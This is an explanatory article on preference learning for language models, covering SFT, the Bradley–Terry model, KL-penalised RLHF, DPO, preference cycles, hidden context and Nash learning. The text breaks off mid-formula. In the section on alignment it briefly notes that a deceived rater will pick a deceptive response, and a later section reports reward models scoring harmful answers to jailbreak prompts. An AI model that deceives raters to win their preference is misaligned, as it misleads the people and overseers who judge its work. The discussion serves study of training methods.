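# Preference learning for language models: the goal, the model, the data, the feedback and the algorithm

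## Language models, responses and human comparisons

Preference learning trains a language model on people's choices between responses, so that people prefer what the model writes afterwards to what it wrote before. In a typical round, someone supplies a prompt, such as a request to explain mortgages to a ten-year-old. The model writes two responses, a person picks the better one, and training then makes responses like the chosen one more likely. Developers do this with thousands of prompts late in training, when the model can already write fluent text. Winata, Zhao and colleagues survey these methods for text, sound and images in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*.

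### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a response, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end.

Write x for the prompt and y for the whole response, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens already written:

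π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the response has three tokens: "Canberra", a full stop and the end marker. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the response is their product, 0.36. Real responses are far longer, so the product becomes tiny. For 200 tokens at 0.9 each, it is less than one in a billion. Researchers therefore usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, and they care less about a response's raw probability than about how it compares with, for example, its probability before training.

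The symbol π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. The model gives nearly any string of text some probability, and training changes those probabilities. If a model insults one user in fifty, it gives insulting responses too much probability, and training shifts some of that probability to other responses.

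### What imitation teaches

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting it to make each next token in that text more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and considerable skill this way, but also errors and abuse, because the objective treats all text alike. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) add in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that the text may not contain any examples of how to do what a person asks. A pretrained model may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

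More pretraining does not obviously help. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful assistant needs to understand the misconception, if only to correct it, but a model that imitated the population perfectly would assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows what the model imitates to good responses. People write these responses to a set of prompts, and training raises their probability, token by token, with the same objective as in pretraining. In the experiment by Ouyang and others at OpenAI, SFT used about 13,000 prompts. Raters preferred the resulting model to the pretrained one, even when the pretrained one had a carefully built prompt full of examples.

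SFT does not compare responses. Its penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the human wrote. Suppose a human summarizes someone's message as "She flies on Tuesday and feels anxious." If the model gave "Tuesday" a probability of 0.1 because it favored "Thursday", and gave "anxious" 0.1 because it favored "nervous", both tokens receive the same penalty, about 2.3. But "Thursday" would give the reader the wrong day for the flight, while "nervous" would barely change the meaning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists this failure to distinguish important errors from minor ones among its reasons for moving beyond imitation. It also notes that the objective pulls the model towards every demonstration in the data, including the poor ones.

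Collecting better demonstrations helps, and Rafailov and others call SFT on high-quality responses the most straightforward form of preference learning. But whoever chooses the examples decides which responses are better before training, and the discarded responses contribute nothing. If the data includes two acceptable responses to the same prompt, SFT raises the probability of both, and its objective has no way to represent that people like one of them more.

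### Why people compare instead of writing or scoring

People can sometimes recognise good behaviour that they cannot demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced this problem with simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, because a human has no way of moving a one-legged body with oddly placed joints. The gap is smaller for text, but most people can still tell which of two summaries is clearer even if they couldn't write a better one. Rafailov and others say only that relative judgements are "often" easier to collect than expert demonstrations. That qualification seems right, since comparing two long legal memos carefully takes time.

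A rater could instead score each response out of ten, but people use the scale differently, and the same person's scoring drifts over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though they did not publish a measurement of this. They did test whether a program learns better from comparisons or from scores when a computer generates both without error. Comparisons worked clearly better on the simulated robots, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale, but neither worked consistently better on Atari video games.

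Statisticians studying food tasting had reached a similar view decades earlier. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that judging taste, smell or colour is easier when the judge has only a few samples at a time and does not tire.

Each comparison carries little information. If a person picks response A over response B, we don't learn whether both were excellent or both were dreadful. To collect more comparisons at once, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. Raters can also disagree, even when the judgement is easy to make. Those who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

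### The sigmoid, the reference policy and KL divergence

Training needs numbers, and the basic one is the reward, a number that says how good a response to a prompt is taken to be. Rewards can be any size, positive or negative, whereas the chance that a rater picks one response over another has to lie between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function converts between the two:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of paired choices, the probability that the rater picks the first response is σ(z), where z is the first response's reward minus the second's. If the rewards are equal, the probability is σ(0) = 0.5. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

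The reference policy is a frozen copy of a model, usually the one produced by SFT, that serves as a baseline for measuring how the policy changes during training. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference policy. If training raises the probability of A to 0.8, A becomes 1.6 times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

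KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, sums up the movement over all responses. Take the logarithm of that ratio for each response, then average, weighting each response by its probability under the new policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], summed over all responses y

In the example, B's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, so the sum is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. If the policy had not changed, the result would be zero. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.22, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on their order.

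Developers commonly subtract the KL divergence, multiplied by a weight β, from the reward that the policy is trained to maximise. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward is reliable. The second purpose matters because their reward came from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which response people would choose. A reward model trained only on ordinary summaries may give a very high reward to a very strange one.

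### From taste tests to chatbots

The Bradley–Terry model is much older than language models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out for chess in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and Bradley came to the subject through taste and smell testing.

Bradley retells a small example from his 1952 paper with Terry, in which two tasters compared pork roasts from hogs raised on three diets, with five comparisons for each pair of diets. One taster chose the first diet in only one of its ten comparisons, while the other chose it in seven of ten. When the two tasters' choices are pooled, the diets look nearly equal, with eight, twelve and ten wins out of twenty. Bradley attributed the large overall effect in the data to disagreement between the tasters.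 A single scale fitted to the pooled choices would have described neither of them, and training one model on many raters' choices carries the same risk.

Jiang and colleagues describe programs of the 1990s that took human advice written in a programming language, and programs of the 2000s that learned from numerical rewards from users. Learning from comparisons came later, and Christiano and others scaled it up in 2017. Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a simulated robot to maximise the predicted reward. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning that had access to the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves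 in under an hour. Atari games were harder, and on Qbert the program trained on human comparisons never got past the first level.

The method reached language models by 2019, when Ziegler and others used it on several writing tasks, including summarizing posts from the website Reddit. In 2020, Stiennon and others returned to the Reddit task with larger models and closer contact with their raters. They measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one written by the person who wrote the post. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on human comparisons won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate these human-written summaries won 43%. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of the preference for them. Correcting for length reduced that preference by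 about five percentage points, but the larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time.

The method became famous in 2022, when Ouyang and others applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, using the judgements of about 40 contractors and prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. They began with SFT, then trained a reward model on rankings, then used reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward with a KL penalty. This sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters preferred the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

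These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of preference learning, because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions and part of the gap is due to SFT. The fairer figure is InstructGPT's win rate against a model trained with SFT alone, which was still large at about 73%. This figure reflects the judgments of particular people, and Ouyang and others acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to human values in general. However, a separate group of raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

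These models are now outdated, as are the baselines behind the percentages, but the training method, RLHF, has lasted. It was effective but awkward to run, because it kept several models in memory at once and its reinforcement learning stage could become unstable. In 2023 Rafailov and others proposed a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters and reported results at least as good as those of RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, presents DPO as close to ordinary supervised learning. Zhao's monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), covers DPO and RLHF in the same chapter.

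Many variants appeared after DPO, and surveys tended to sort them into two groups, reinforcement learning and methods resembling SFT. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) thought this split hid how much the groups had in common. In *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, they proposed describing every method by the same four elements: the model, the data, the feedback and the algorithm.

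## What it means for a model's responses to be preferred

Before dividing preference learning into its elements, Gao and colleagues define it. They start from P(x, y), a "distribution of the general human preference" over a prompt x and a response y. Preference learning takes a language model and produces a new one whose response to the prompt comes out higher under P:

P(x, y_θ′(x)) > P(x, y_θ(x))

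Here θ and θ′ are the model's parameters before and after training, and y_θ(x) is the model's response to x. The formula expresses a simple idea, that people like the new responses better than the old ones, but it is hard to take literally.

### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality uses P as a score, where higher means better, but a probability can be a poor measure of quality. Probabilities in a distribution must add up to one, and a good condolence letter can take thousands of forms, so even an ideal distribution would give each of them a tiny probability. "Sorry for your loss" might be far more probable than any single letter without being better than any of them.

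Preference data doesn't directly supply such a score either. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) take the basic quantity to be the probability that people prefer y to y′, given x. That probability depends on two responses, while P(x, y) takes only one. Deriving a single number for each response requires an extra assumption about how people choose, such as the Bradley–Terry model.

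The notation y_θ(x) also treats the model as having a single response to each prompt. This is accurate if the program always takes the most probable token, but programs usually draw tokens at random, and then the inequality compares two random draws. It could hold on every draw only if the new model's worst possible response beat the old model's best. That is impossible because both models give nearly every string some probability, so they can write nearly all the same responses.

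The definition also does not specify whether responses must improve on every prompt or only on average. It is therefore unclear whether a model that got better at recipes and worse at tax questions would qualify.

The definition is still usable despite these problems. A survey of many methods needs a loose definition, and averaging solves most of the problems. But several averages are possible, and they lead to different models.

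### Win rate against a baseline

The most direct repair is to draw a prompt, draw one response from the new model and one from a baseline, and ask how likely a rater is to pick the new model's response. The average of that probability is the win rate:

win rate = average of p(y beats y′ | x), with y drawn from the new model and y′ from the baseline

The baseline can be the old model, a competitor's model or a set of human-written responses. A model identical to its baseline gets 50%.

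*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that the only evaluations that meet two conditions are forms of win rate. First, when there is just one prompt, one response and one baseline response, the evaluation rises with the probability that the rater picks the response over the baseline. Second, each response counts in proportion to how often the model writes it, and prompts and baseline responses count in proportion to how often they occur.

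The proportionality condition implies that a model alternating between two responses can never rate higher than a model that always gives the better one, and therefore that variety has no value of its own. Zhang and Ranganath could reply that a rater who sees one pair at a time can't tell whether a model repeats itself, so the data contain no information about variety. That seems right, but this limit of the data doesn't show that variety is worthless.

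Their proof also allows any increasing function to be applied to the preference probability before averaging, and the choice of function can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of winning every comparison, while another has a 95% chance on half the prompts and a 20% chance on the rest. The first model has the higher win rate, 60% to 57.5%. Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), grow without limit as p approaches 1, and averaging them instead puts the second model ahead, about 0.78 to 0.41.

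The log-odds version matters because, under the Bradley–Terry model, maximising it also maximises expected reward. In that model, the log-odds that y beats y′ are y's reward minus y′'s. Their average is therefore the new model's average reward minus the baseline's, and the baseline's average is constant. Zhang and Ranganath therefore treat reward maximisation as one kind of win-rate maximisation, valid if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

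In the example used from here on, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The old model, which is also the baseline and the reference policy, gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Against a response drawn from the old model, A wins about 35% of the time, B 57% and C 76%. The new model with the highest win rate therefore always gives C, as does the one with the highest expected reward.

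### Reward minus a penalty for moving

The KL penalty in RLHF discourages a model from always giving C. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

with both sums running over all responses. A short derivation finds the best policy. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

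J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) would be probabilities if they added up to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting π* back into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. This policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the best policy, because dividing by Z cancels the constant.

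*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula from theories of human choice, in which a person maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a default. The paper also points out that nobody computes the formula exactly for a language model because the sums run over far too many responses. Training therefore only approximates π*.

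With three responses, though, the arithmetic is easy. At β = 1, the products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for A, 0.3 × 2.718 ≈ 0.82 for B and 0.2 × 7.389 ≈ 1.48 for C. Dividing each by their sum, about 2.79, gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Expected reward rises from 0.7 to 1.35, and the KL divergence is 0.32, so the objective is 1.03. Always giving C gives a reward of 2 but has a KL penalty of 1.61, so the objective is 0.39, which is worse than the 0.7 from not training.

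The new model's win rate over the old one is about 63%. If we draw one response from each model, the new model's response has the higher reward in 57% of cases, the two are the same in 28%, and the new one is worse in 15%. So the survey's inequality fails on 43% of draws, even though the new model is the best possible policy under the objective.

The table gives the results for several values of β:

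| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | Win rate over the old model | New draw worse than old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 51% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 63% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 71% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 76% | 0% |

At β = 0.1 the model gives something other than C about 7 times in 100,000. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual setting between 0.01 and 0.1. How strongly a given β favours high-reward responses depends on how far apart the rewards are, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. If the rewards were 0, 0.1 and 0.2, then β = 0.1 would give the same probabilities as β = 1 does here.

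The penalty gives only a very weak guarantee against collapse onto one response. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, so does π*. But at β = 0.1, response A has a probability of about five in a billion, so users will almost never see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the more useful account, that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards one response, while the penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning.

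*Beyond RLHF* (2025) raises a more basic objection. As developers collect more data, they ought to be able to relax a safeguard like the KL penalty. But as the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the best policy gives only a single response to each prompt, which makes it a bad language model. If they keep β fixed, the penalty continues to limit what the model learns, however much data they collect. This is a real dilemma if the penalty exists only to guard against errors in the reward. It's less of one if developers value variety or closeness to the old model for its own sake, because β is then part of the goal and there is no reason to shrink it. Somebody still has to choose β, though, because people's choices between responses don't determine it.

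The penalty also makes the best policy depend on which increasing function is applied to the preference probabilities. Zhang and Ranganath show that, without the penalty, every increasing function leads to the same best policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Winata and colleagues describe a general objective, due to Azar and others, that averages a non-decreasing function of the preference probability and subtracts the KL penalty. Choosing the log-odds as the function gives the objective of RLHF and DPO. Using the probability itself gives a penalised win rate. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the best policy for this second objective, which has the same form as π* but with each response's average chance of winning in place of its reward.

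In the example at β = 1, this raises C's probability only from 0.20 to 0.26, whereas using reward raised it to 0.53. Unlike rewards, which have no upper limit, chances of winning lie between 0 and 1, so the ratio of one response's probability to another's can grow by at most a factor of exp(1/β), however much people like the first response.

### Matching a target distribution

The goal can also be stated as bringing the policy as close as possible to π*, since this is equivalent to maximising β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), the last line of the derivation. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) uses this equivalence to describe RLHF as one case of approximating a target distribution. Kim and colleagues take matching π* as the goal itself and prove how quickly training approaches it. They call this view stricter than reward maximisation but arguably more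 natural.

It is stricter because a model can overshoot the target. A policy that always gives C has the highest possible reward and win rate, but it misses a target in which C has a probability of 0.53. Kim and colleagues find this problem in REBEL, an algorithm that trains in rounds and penalises the model for moving away from the previous round's model instead of the original one. If every round works perfectly, each multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), and ten rounds at β = 1 produce the bottom row of the table. Expected reward rises in every round, so a developer who tracks only reward would not notice the problem.

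The difficulty is deciding what the target should be. Kim and colleagues use π*, which depends on the old model and on β. *Beyond RLHF* instead supposes that there is an ideal language model and that people's choices reveal its probabilities, with the chance that a beats b given by

π_ideal(a)^γ / ( π_ideal(a)^γ + π_ideal(b)^γ )

where γ is a number that the researcher sets. With γ = 1, the ideal model in the example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, whatever the old model did. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) aims at the distribution of the preferred responses in the data, and notes that it means an annotator's preference, not one that all humans share. This is at least a reading on which the survey's P really is a distribution. If raters produced the data by choosing between pairs drawn from the old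 model, the target comes to about 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30. So the same raters, making the same choices, would support giving C 53%, 67% or 30% of the time.

Whether a good model should ever give A depends on why raters sometimes choose it. If the prompt asks for a cat's name, people's tastes differ, and a model that varies its suggestions serves them better than one that always suggests Luna. If the prompt asks for 17 × 6, raters who choose the wrong answer have made a mistake, and the model should not reproduce it. Both cases can produce the same preference probabilities. Matching a target suits the first case and maximising suits the second, but developers generally apply one objective, with one β, to both.

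### Alignment, RLHF and instruction tuning

"Preference learning" also has an older and wider meaning. Pukdee and colleagues use the term for learning to predict which of two items people will prefer, a problem that also comes up in recommendation systems and psychology. The goal in that sense is accurate prediction, whereas for language models prediction is at most a step towards changing what the model writes.

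Alignment is a broader aim than preference learning. Gao and colleagues, following Kenton and others, describe it as creating an agent that behaves as a human wants, and they count preference learning as one category of methods for achieving it. Zeng and colleagues go further and require outcomes that the user intends or prefers, without side effects such as deception or manipulation. Comparing two responses may not reveal deception, because a deceived rater will choose the deceptive response. Many papers nevertheless use "alignment" and "preference learning" interchangeably. *Beyond RLHF* defines alignment as improving a model's responses using human preferences, which is what the survey calls preference learning. The word "alignment" in a technical paper's title may therefore have either meaning.

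RLHF is one procedure for preference learning. Researchers also call the KL-penalised objective "the RLHF objective", which is confusing because DPO pursues the same objective without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO by rearranging the formula for π* to express the reward as β log [ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] plus β log Z, which is the same for every response to the prompt. The β log Z term cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards, so developers can train with DPO without computing Z.

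It is less clear whether instruction tuning counts as preference learning. Instruction tuning is SFT on instructions paired with good responses. Gao and colleagues leave it out of their survey, but it can satisfy their inequality, since it made GPT-3's responses more preferred. By the same test, a longer pretraining run could count as preference learning too.

In practice, preference learning differs from instruction tuning in that it uses feedback on responses. If a person writes one answer to each instruction and the model imitates it, that is instruction tuning. If the model writes eight answers, a rater picks the best and the model imitates that one, the survey counts it as preference learning, even though the training step is the same.

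## From pairwise choices to a single score

The example so far has given responses A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but raters don't supply such numbers. They choose between responses, and developers have to infer the rewards from the choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

p(y beats y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )

### How choices become rewards

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each response's reward with random error and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of picking the first response is exactly the sigmoid of the reward difference. Normally distributed errors give a slightly different S-shaped curve, which Thurstone's 1927 model uses.

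*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) instead attributes the randomness to the choice of rater. Each rater has a fixed bias for or against each response and always makes the same choice, but the developer doesn't know which rater will compare the responses. Both accounts assume that each response has one true reward and that people's judgements scatter around it in the same way for every response.

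To fit the model, a program searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose raters have compared every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and so many times that we know exactly what share of them prefers each one. Raising r(y) slightly then changes the log-probability of the choices in proportion to

Σ [ p(y beats z) − σ( r(y) − r(z) ) ], summed over the other responses z

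At the best fit, this sum is zero for every response. The model therefore predicts each response's total wins correctly, even though it may be wrong about every individual pair. Munos, Valko and colleagues prove a general version of this, for pairs drawn from any policy, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The response with the most wins therefore also gets the highest reward. If we count each response as winning half the time against itself, every response is compared with the same set of responses, and only a higher reward can produce more predicted wins.

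### What a single number commits us to

Only differences between rewards for the same prompt matter. Zhao proves that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so rewards of 100, 101 and 102 describe the same raters as 0, 1 and 2. The amount can differ from prompt to prompt, so if a poem has a reward of 3 and an answer about tax has a reward of 2, we can't conclude that the poem is better. These constants don't affect the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, but they would mislead a developer who used average rewards to find the prompts that a model handles badly. Sun and others propose having raters compare responses to different prompts, and find no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. Their proposal would put rewards for different prompts on a common scale, although it's hard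 to say what a rater means by preferring a good poem to a good answer about tax.

The model also requires preferences to be transitive in a strict numerical sense. If 90% of raters prefer B to A and 90% prefer C to B, the odds are 9 to 1 each time. The model multiplies these odds and predicts that C beats A by 81 to 1, or about 99% of the time. If the true figure were 92%, most raters would still prefer C to B, B to A, and C to A, but no set of rewards could reproduce all three percentages. Munos and colleagues cite work by Bertrand and others showing that Elo ratings, the version of this model used in chess, can fail in this way even when preferences contain no cycles.

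Finally, the formula has no term for the rater, so it makes the same prediction for everyone. In effect, it treats the whole population as one noisy rater.

### Cycles

Suppose three groups of equal size rank the responses. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, although each person's own preferences are consistent.

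No reward can represent this, because A's reward would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. Each response wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one of the other two and 1/3 with the other, so all three have the same total number of wins and the fitted rewards are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if people had no preference, and more data doesn't change this. Someone who knew about the circle could predict 2/3 of the choices correctly, compared with 1/2 for the fitted model.

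It is unclear how often cycles occur in the preferences of people who rate language models. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Swamy, Dann and colleagues argue that preferences pooled from many raters are unlikely to be transitive, but they rely on psychology and economics papers from 1954 to 1970. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says more cautiously that cycles are quite possible.

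More recently, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) counts intransitive verdicts by language models acting as judges on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and varies the order of the responses so that a bias towards one position doesn't create false cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in models' own choices as the result of mixing several consistent orderings, much like the three groups above. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds a preference model with separate transitive and cyclic parts. It hypothesizes that human preferences have both parts but does not show that they do.

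Human preference data is badly suited to showing whether preferences form cycles. According to Sun and colleagues, a typical dataset compares each response only once, so its comparisons can't form a cycle. Each ranking that Ouyang and others collected puts the responses in order, so a cycle could appear only if several raters ranked the same responses.

A raw count of cycles, whether from people or language models, doesn't show that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, because noise can also produce cycles. If the model held exactly for three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and we asked one random rater about each pair, the answers would form a cycle about 13% of the time. With equal rewards, this would happen 25% of the time. Under the model, both directions around the cycle are equally likely, so a proper test would ask many people about the same three responses and check whether one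 direction is more common.

### Divided raters

When raters disagree, the fitted reward can contradict majority votes even if those votes form no cycle. Suppose 55% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and everyone prefers B to C. Adding up each response's winning shares gives 1.10 for A, 1.45 for B and 0.45 for C. If pairs are sampled evenly, the fitted reward ranks the responses by these totals, so B comes first. With C's reward set to 0, the best fit is about 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B.

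| Comparison | Cycle: true share | Cycle: fitted | Divided raters: true share | Divided raters: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50% | 55% | 37% |
| B over C | 67% | 50% | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 33% | 50% | 55% | 73% |

For the divided raters, the model predicts each response's total correctly but gets every individual prediction wrong, including its prediction that most people prefer B to A.

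Many would consider B a fair compromise, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 45% of people. But nobody decided to look for a compromise, and the result depends on how often C appears in the data. If the developer draws both responses in each pair from a policy, B comes first only if that policy produces C more than a tenth of the time. Below that, A comes first, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed. Training usually makes poor responses rarer, so a developer who collects new comparisons from the trained model may get the opposite order. Munos and others prove that this dependence on the sampling policy arises whenever the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the preferences exactly.

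### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that, with evenly sampled pairs, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average chance of winning a comparison, which is the voting rule known as the Borda count.

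The Borda count doesn't measure how much people care. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on the choices of its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it would give users an average gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of the choices go against showing it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

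Siththaranjan and others also prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has, because a small gain and a life-changing one produce the same vote. They don't conclude that developers should always maximise average benefit, since that could mean catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 55% who rank A, B, C report A, C, B instead, the totals become 1.10 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C, and their favourite wins. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but users whose ratings shape a product they depend on may have more.

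Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on all the data. They then measured how often each model gave a harmful response a higher reward than a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful responses. The rate was 52% for the model trained only on helpfulness data. It was 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness data, but that model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful of two ordinary responses. The model trained on all the data had a rate of 25%. Its training data didn't include which criterion each rater had used, so it averaged the two.

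### Scoring pairs instead of responses

A model can instead take both responses and predict the preference probability directly. It can then learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Its ideal predictions also don't depend on how often each response appears in the data, though with limited data it will be less accurate on rare pairs.

A model that reads two responses together needs 4,950 predictions to compare 100 responses with one another, while a reward model needs 100. The pairwise model's prediction may also change when the two responses swap places in the input. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by giving each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest case, the list has two numbers, which we can draw as an arrow on a page. The log-odds that one response beats another are then the product of the two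 arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. If three arrows point 120 degrees apart and each has a squared length of 0.8, every response beats the next one around the circle with a probability of 2/3. Fixing one of the two numbers at the same value for all responses gives the Bradley–Terry model again.

Zhang and colleagues built a cyclic test set, on which they report almost perfect accuracy for their model and chance-level accuracy for Bradley–Terry. This result confirms the algebra but does not show how common cycles are. Their model also did better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Each RewardBench prompt has one chosen and one rejected response, so representing cycles is unlikely to explain the gain. The extra numbers may instead help by making the model more flexible.

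### Nash learning

A model of pairs doesn't tell us what the policy should do when every response loses to some other response. Munos and others propose finding a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = the policy π that maximises its lowest win rate, min over π′ of p(π beats π′)

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the player whose response the rater prefers wins. In the cycle, always giving A loses to always giving C two times out of three. Giving each response a third of the time wins half the time against any policy, so that is the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues seek the same solution but call it the "minimax winner", a term from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. An equilibrium policy always exists, and if a reward does explain the choices, the policy maximises that reward.

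A policy trained to beat its latest opponent may move from A to C to B and back to A forever, without reaching the equilibrium. Swamy and others prove that when a single policy plays against itself, the average of all its versions still approaches the equilibrium. In practice, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is the share of the others that it beats.

Storing and averaging many versions of a large language model is expensive, so Munos and others designed Nash-MD, whose latest version approaches the equilibrium by itself. It works with a KL-penalised form of the game. At each step, the current policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference policy, π_mix, and the update is

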